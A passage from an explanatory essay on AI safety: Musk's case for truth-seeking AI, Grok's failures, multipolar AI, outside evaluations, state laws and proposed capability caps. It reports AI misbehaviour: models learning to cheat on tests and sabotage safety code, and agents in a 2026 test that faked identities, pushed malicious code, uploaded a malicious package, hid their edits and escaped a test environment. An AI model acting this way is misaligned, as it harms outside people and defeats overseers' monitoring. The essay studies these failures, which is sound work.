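Musk has also proposed ways to make the AI itself safer, which could keep people safe without implants if they worked. He described them in the June 2025 talk in which he set Neuralink aside. He said the most important thing for safety was "a very rigorous adherence to truth", even when the truth is politically incorrect. This wording comes from a summary of the talk, bigdegenenergy's *Elon Musk: Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, How to Be Useful* (2025). He added that an AI needs empathy for humanity. He also expected five to ten very powerful systems to exist, so that no single one would have runaway power.

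Musk has kept to the idea since. He explained it at greater length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 (*In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*). According to 凤凰网, he also repeated it to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in an interview that came out on 20 October.

### The case for a truthful AI

Musk's argument has roughly these steps:

1. An AI that has to assert falsehoods ends up with beliefs or instructions that contradict each other.
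2. Contradictions make its behaviour unpredictable and possibly dangerous.
3. An AI built to understand the universe has to seek the truth, because a deluded mind understands nothing.
4. It also has to be curious, and humanity is more interesting than a lifeless planet.
5. It will therefore want humanity to survive and spread.

The second step has some support in classical logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. If "the bridge is safe" is true, then so is "the bridge is safe or the moon is made of cheese." If "the bridge is safe" is also false, the moon must be made of cheese. But language models don't reason by strict deduction, and they often contradict themselves without doing anything terrible.

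Musk's example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk told Patel the lesson is that people shouldn't make an AI lie. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks the story is about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Both readings fit. Dropping the secrecy order would have saved that crew, but an order to reach the monolith at any cost could have led HAL to kill them even if it never had to lie.

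Musk also uses "truth" for two different things. In 2025 he warned against forcing an AI to believe falsehoods, and in 2026 he warned against making it say things it doesn't believe. An AI could have accurate beliefs and still lie to people, as HAL did.

### Whether true beliefs lead to good goals

A standard formula for rational choice shows what accurate beliefs can and cannot do:

value of an action = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

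Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each v is how much the AI values that outcome. Seeking the truth improves the probabilities but does not set the values, so two AIs can agree on the facts and still act differently. Suppose both correctly believe that a new power plant would bring them a benefit worth 10 and would certainly poison a town. An AI that counts the poisoning as a loss of 50 values the plant at −40 and does not build it, while one that counts the poisoning as a loss of 1 values the plant at 9 and builds it.

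Patel made this objection with historical examples. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and their devotion to truth in physics did not make them safe to trust with power. Musk answered that scientists stuck in such a system have to work within it, and that the Nazis nearly executed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. Patel replied that von Braun then helped the Nazis. Even on Musk's account, von Braun's knowledge of rockets did not determine how they were used.

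Musk's own argument relies on curiosity, but some philosophers would defend him differently. They would say that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, so a truth-seeking superintelligence would become good by learning. Philosophers disagree about both claims.

Musk's argument about curiosity is better than it first sounds. When Patel asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could make from the same atoms, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free material for only a minuscule number of extra robots, while the AI would lose all the information humanity contains. Musk estimates that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, so even a slight interest in people might save them.

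This works only once the AI has resources beyond Earth. A superintelligence would start on Earth, where for some years it would want the same land and electricity as everyone else. An AI with only a slight interest in humans would also have reason to keep just a sample of them, because it might learn nearly as much about human behaviour from a few million people as from eight billion.

Musk's comparison with robots also assumes that all robots would be the same. Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million varieties of robot, and thezvi adds that it could redesign people to make them more interesting, in ways they might dislike. Thezvi also notes that if the AI's aim is to find out how humanity will develop, the easiest way to get an answer is for humanity to stop developing.

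Being interesting does not guarantee good treatment either. Musk told Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected zones instead. However, interest in chimpanzees also led American researchers to infect them with hepatitis and other diseases for decades, and the US government supported such research until 2015. Wild chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best that people could hope for. Musk replied that an AI "with the right values" would want human civilisation to expand, but this assumes the values that curiosity was supposed to produce.

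Empathy, which Musk mentioned in 2025, would fill the gap, but developers would have to train an AI to have it, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Musk admits that his approach offers "only probabilities" and says that trying is better than not trying.

### What experiments on honesty have found

Experiments support Musk's claim that teaching an AI to deceive is dangerous. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In another version, the code was equally flawed but the user had asked for it to use in a security class, and the model's other answers stayed normal. The apparent bad intent behind the code therefore seems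 to have caused the damage. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported malicious or anti-human answers in up to half of cases for some models.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar in November 2025. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tests, passing without solving the problems. The model also began to sabotage code meant for safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. It did this in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

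These studies show dishonest behaviour spreading to other bad behaviour. Musk's argument depends on the reverse, that training an AI to be truthful makes it behave well in general, and there is less evidence for that. In December 2025 OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 trained to follow each answer with a "confession" of any instructions it had broken. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI said that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. The experiment was not a strong test of whether honesty spreads, because OpenAI rewarded the confessions separately from the answers.

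A 2025 test called MASK found that larger AI models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. It compared what 30 models appeared to believe with their answers under pressure to lie.

Honesty would still be very useful because people could ask an honest AI whether it planned to resist being switched off, and act on the answer. Musk's argument leaves this out. Even if the AI's goals were bad, people could find out about them. This requires the AI to be honest with people, which it does not need to be to do science. Musk told Patel that "Reality is the best verifier", because nobody can fool physics. A test on a rocket engine shows whether the engine works, but not whether the AI that designed it told the engineers everything it knew. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk agreed that developers need good tools for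 tracing where a model's thinking went wrong or turned deceptive.

### Grok as a test case

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok, which he wants to be the most truth-seeking AI. Grok answers questions on his social network, X, so its failures have been very public.

In May 2025, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and published the prompt.

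Two months later, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of old instructions, which for 16 hours made Grok copy views from posts on X, including extremist ones. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one instruction began "You tell it like it is" and told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

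xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, in an apology that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. It removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

If xAI's explanation is right, the incident is awkward for Musk's theory. Grok's instructions encouraged it to be blunt, and it repeated lies without anyone having forced it to believe something false for the sake of politeness. Politically incorrect statements can be false too, and an AI that tries to sound fearless may not check them.

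Users soon also found that the new Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions and should find out what its company thought. The company then changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

Grok's later record is mixed. Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (2026) described how Grok criticised Musk in November 2026 for associating with a Nazi on X. That is evidence of candour, since a company that wanted only flattery would have trained Grok not to do this. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children and that Musk's companies had ignored warnings from staff. No court has tested these claims yet. But the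 alleged harm would not involve any false belief, so a more truthful Grok could have caused it just as easily.

This shows that a company building a truth-seeking AI has to decide what counts as truth and then write instructions and choose training data accordingly, though it doesn't prove that such an AI is impossible. Users therefore depend on the company's judgement as well as the AI's. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see some of those decisions, but not how the company trained the model.

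### Several AIs instead of one

Musk has wanted to spread control of AI since at least 2016, when he argued that it had to be democratised, according to Summify's *Elon Musk : How to Build the Future*. At AI Startup School, his interviewer said that competition had reduced the worst danger, a single rapidly improving AI controlled by one person. Musk agreed and gave his estimate of five to ten systems, about four of them in the United States. When the interviewer asked whether these systems would do research or try to attack each other, Musk said probably all of the above, according to Roger's Note.

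The idea resembles the balance of power between countries. If several AIs are about equally strong, each has a reason to stop any other from taking over, and together they may be able to do so. Whether this makes people safer depends on how much harm one dangerous system could do before the others stopped it. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, independently of the rest. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe under two opposite assumptions:

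| Number of systems | If one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe | If one safe system is enough to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

An engineered virus comes closer to the first assumption, because releasing one is easier than protecting everyone from it. Cyberattacks may come closer to the second, since a safe AI could find and repair weaknesses before a dangerous one used them. But the systems would not be independent, because companies use similar methods and data and copy each other's successes. If the systems were either all safe or all dangerous, the risk would be 10% however many there were.

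Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects about as many systems as Musk does but finds that number frightening. He told Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top AIs, about ten minds will "decide almost everything". Copies of one AI share its values, so a million of them add a lot of power but no independent judgement. He also warned that whoever controls all the AIs will not need other people.

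### Whether rivals would protect people

A balance of power protects those strong enough to take part in it, and people would be weaker than every AI. In 1884 and 1885, rival powers met in Berlin, with no African ruler present, to agree on rules for dividing up Africa. The powers were strong enough to deter one another, and the agreement helped them avoid fighting over the continent.

Weaker countries have sometimes done better. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a neutral country between their colonies to a border with the other, though it still had to give up a lot of territory. People might survive among rival AIs in the same way, if each AI would rather leave them alone than let another have their resources. But the AIs could also agree to divide those resources, and they might keep such an agreement more easily than human governments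 do, for instance by letting each other inspect their code.

People would be much safer if at least one powerful AI cared about them and could warn or defend them. That is a good reason to want several separate attempts at alignment. At least one of those attempts has to succeed, because rivalry alone would not make any AI care about people.

### What competition does to safety

Competing companies have less time to be careful. Grok 4 came out within days of the "MechaHitler" posts, and Fortune (2025) judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety to try to overtake OpenAI. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought, that xAI had "fallen behind". By then, thezvi had written that xAI's former safety team was gone and that Musk had dismissed such teams as powerless, saying safety was everyone's job.

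At the same meeting, Musk said that AI will inevitably escape human control, so SpaceX has to build it before others do. Landymore (2026) says in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that this makes no sense, and asks why it would matter who built it first. Musk could answer that whoever builds it first chooses its values while people can still influence them. But the winner would then have to get those values right, which is harder to do in a race.

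Musk knows that competition can backfire. He told Isaacson that he helped start OpenAI to break big companies' hold on AI, but that its later shift to a commercial business set off the fiercest race of all. He said that Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded to be safer, intensified that race. EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) describes Isaacson's impression that AI's builders feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. Like niplav, Musk expects competition to push people out of decision-making. He told Patel that companies made up only of AI and robots will far outperform any that keep "humans in the loop".

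Musk's remedy is to have rival companies inspect each other's models. According to a Chinese translation of the Isaacson interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he proposed that each leading company give its main competitors full access to a new model a week before release. If they found that it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the company would have to delay the release and fix the problem. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and a week may be too short to detect that a model is hiding its goals. The check would also come too late to prevent any harm the model had already done inside the company. Musk doubted that OpenAI could take part, because he no longer trusts Altman.

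The rivals also depend on each other commercially. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), even though Musk has publicly attacked Anthropic's chatbot. A company that supplies a rival's computing could restrain that rival in an emergency, but both also have a large financial incentive not to expose each other's failures.

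Despite all this, several rival systems are probably safer than one system controlled by a single owner. The owner of the only superintelligence could use it to take over a government, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with. If its values were wrong, no other system could expose the mistake. With rival systems, users who doubt Grok's account of South Africa can ask another company's chatbot, and a government can switch suppliers. These benefits already exist, and they don't depend on the AIs caring about anyone.

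They do require people to remain in charge of the AIs. As long as people are in charge, rivalry limits what Musk, Altman or any other owner can do with an AI. But Musk told Patel that it would be "foolish to assume" people could control an intelligence a million times greater than their own. If he is right, the balance between owners will eventually become a balance between AIs, and people will be safe only if some of those AIs already have the goal of protecting them.

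## Alignment research, outside checks and limits on AI capability

The main task of alignment research is to give AI the goal of protecting people. Outsiders can check how well developers are doing this, and limits on AI's abilities could give developers more time. None of this requires changes to anyone's brain. Some of this work was already under way in 2026, when only a few dozen people had received brain implants, so the main doubt is whether these approaches work.

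### Training, inspecting and testing an AI

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it answers questions or carries out tasks, and training reinforces the results that score well. The scores may come from a model trained to predict people's ratings, from an automatic check such as whether a program runs, or from another AI that judges answers against written principles.

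AI judges can give feedback much faster than people can. Someone who needs two minutes to compare two answers can make 240 comparisons in an eight-hour day, while an AI can make millions. But a judge built from a model similar to the one it is judging may miss the same errors, and any scoring system rewards tricks that it can't detect. In one example of the damage this can do, an Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tests and then sabotaged code for safety research.

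Researchers also inspect a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. To find out whether these contain information about deception, researchers can record them during honest and dishonest statements, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two. Arbaugh's decoder turns brain activity into cursor movements in much the same way. The method is far easier to use on an AI, because Arbaugh's implant picks up only a tiny fraction of his neurons, while developers can record every activation, rerun the model from any moment and change a single number to see what happens.

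Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, considers this much harder than testing abilities, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, as well as whether it can. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If n independent tests find no bad behaviour, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, it could be about one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as it does in normal use.

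### The July 2026 test incident

AISI saw serious misbehaviour in July 2026 while testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation.

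Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

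The agent deceived people as a way to finish its task, though nobody had told it to. Mistakes in some prompts had led it to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions and that it can't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing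 the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during exercises that should have been offline. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it with clearer signs that the targets were real, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An inspection of its internals gave weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

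Anthropic's pre-release tests had not pointed to misbehaviour this serious. One of its new monitors, an AI that reads other models' reasoning, would also have missed the Python incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real. But monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

The investigation also gives some reason for hope. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training made models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. Developers can therefore noticeably improve safety within months, though a model that does serious harm in about 30% of trials is still very unsafe.

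### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

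The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version also suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

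If METR is right, the protection will weaken as the models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, alignment researchers might have only about a year before AI can replace the best of them. They would still have an advantage over supporters of merging, because they can test a new method on the next model.

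### Bengio's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, wants to avoid the problem of giving an AI the right goals. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. With no goals of its own, the system would have no motive to resist or mislead its users. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

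The system could help scientists directly or act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm under every plausible theory and add up the results:

P(harm) = P(T₁) × P(harm if T₁) + P(T₂) × P(harm if T₂) + …

Here P(T₁) is the probability that the first theory is true. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being true and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 10% chance of being true and implies a 30% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is about 3.1%. If the limit were 1%, the guardrail would block the action, but a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

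The early results are mostly mathematical. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a guardrail can put an upper limit on the probability of harm even when the true theory is unknown, by relying on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. But no computer can check every theory about the real world, so a practical system would need a neural network to approximate the calculation. That approximation could fail in the unfamiliar situations where people most need it. Someone would also have to define harm precisely enough for the system to predict it.

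A good predictor can also easily become part of an agent. A user could ask it which of a thousand plans would make the most money, carry out that plan and repeat. Companies also want AI that does work for them, so they might not buy a system that only answers questions. The guardrail has better commercial prospects because companies could keep their agents. It could arrive well before mass-market implants if researchers solve the approximation problem, but nobody knows how long that will take.

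### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside checks matter because developers have commercial reasons to judge their own models leniently. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He wanted them to check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

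Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in several organisations and let them monitor how much AI research is done by AI. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the work at OpenAI as Apollo's first pilot.

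*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is an early example of such access. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

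Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before METR's access began that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic's staff and dependent on permission that Anthropic could withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with bank regulation is too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Having several evaluators reduces the problem, but a law guaranteeing their access would reduce it much more.

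Auditors normally compare a company's records with an agreed standard, but the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. An independent evaluator with full access could still reach the wrong answer, though that access might help to develop better tests.

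### What the law requires

Three American states have made some disclosure compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties:

| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
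| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them, so the publicity may deter them more than the fine. The laws mostly require companies to tell the public what they are doing, and leave them to decide how much risk to accept.

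Most of these duties will apply years before healthy people can buy a brain implant. The exception is Illinois's audits, which may come too late because the first is due in 2028, after the earliest dates forecast for AI that can replace the best researchers.

### A cap on superintelligence

Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but somebody then has to stop its developer. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared rules for this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI, but with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit (quoted in Downes, 2026).

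Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They had been less willing to consider stopping in 2023, when they and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

The new proposal needs a way to measure AI's abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

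perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasoning, mathematics and hacking have improved along with loss, even as many ordinary tests became too easy to be useful. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing them would help competitors but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures.

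Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair until companies agree on a numerical limit and have to prove their safeguards before passing it.

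### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss measures a model only as it stands after pretraining and doesn't capture what it learns from reinforcement learning.

Some older OpenAI models show how much this leaves out. Kaplan's comparison, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, uses a score that combines many tests:

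| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A cap on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

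His other objection is that companies could cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very useful, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Other tricks would be harder to spot. Suppose a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one half, for a perplexity of 2. Training it to give one piece in a hundred a probability of one in a million would raise its perplexity to about 2.28, though it would be just as good at everything else.

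Larsen and his colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, still think a cap would be better than nothing. They expect competent auditors to catch the worst cheating and companies to improve the rules over time. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap was in force. If developers learned each year to train an equally good model with a third of the computing, the same data centre could do nine times as much useful training after two years. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole its methods, could then advance very quickly. They also think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could build more capable systems despite the cap.

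### Bans, verification and competition

Others want a firmer limit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did people from across American politics. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide halt.

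Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His request was less specific than the proposal Altman and Brockman published the same day. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. More governments might accept this than a ban, but they could disagree about what counts as control.

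Any such agreement needs verification, because each company would gain by secretly breaking it. Large training runs require huge data centres, which are easier to monitor than laptops. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record what their chips do and publish the share of computing used to make AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%. They concede that companies could cheat under the basic scheme, but estimate that stronger auditing would limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to expose a company that had hardly slowed down.

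Competition may be harder to solve. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents escaped from a closed test environment. Constantin reports that the company says the pause had a "real competitive cost". A shared cap would spread that disadvantage, but only among the companies that accepted it. If a rival outside the agreement were six months behind and kept up its pace, it would reach the cap in six months and then pass it. A cap among American companies could therefore gain some time, but a long-lasting one would need other countries to join.

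If companies did agree, they could start almost at once, because they already measure loss during training. An international treaty would take longer, and OpenAI's leaders warned in 2023 that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year. So a cap that inspectors can enforce on ten giant data centres might become unenforceable once a thousand smaller ones could exceed it. Even so, governments could write and sign a treaty in less time than Neuralink needs to follow its first LINK patients.

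### How enhancement could move the cap

A cap that compares AI with people would probably rise if people became more intelligent. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as human abilities grow, but neither of the two principles mentions implants or genetic enhancement, so this is an inference from their wording. Perplexity doesn't measure human ability, so someone would also have to decide how much extra AI capability a given improvement in humans justifies.

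The effect of a cap on AI capability would depend heavily on which people it is measured against. Suppose the cap allowed AI to be twice as capable as the most capable humans, and implants made a small group three times as capable as everyone else. AI could then be six times as capable as people without implants, who would find it harder to supervise. Tying the cap to what unenhanced people can monitor would avoid this. If the cap rose with enhancement instead, AI companies would have a commercial reason to fund enhancement, and OpenAI already invests in Merge Labs.
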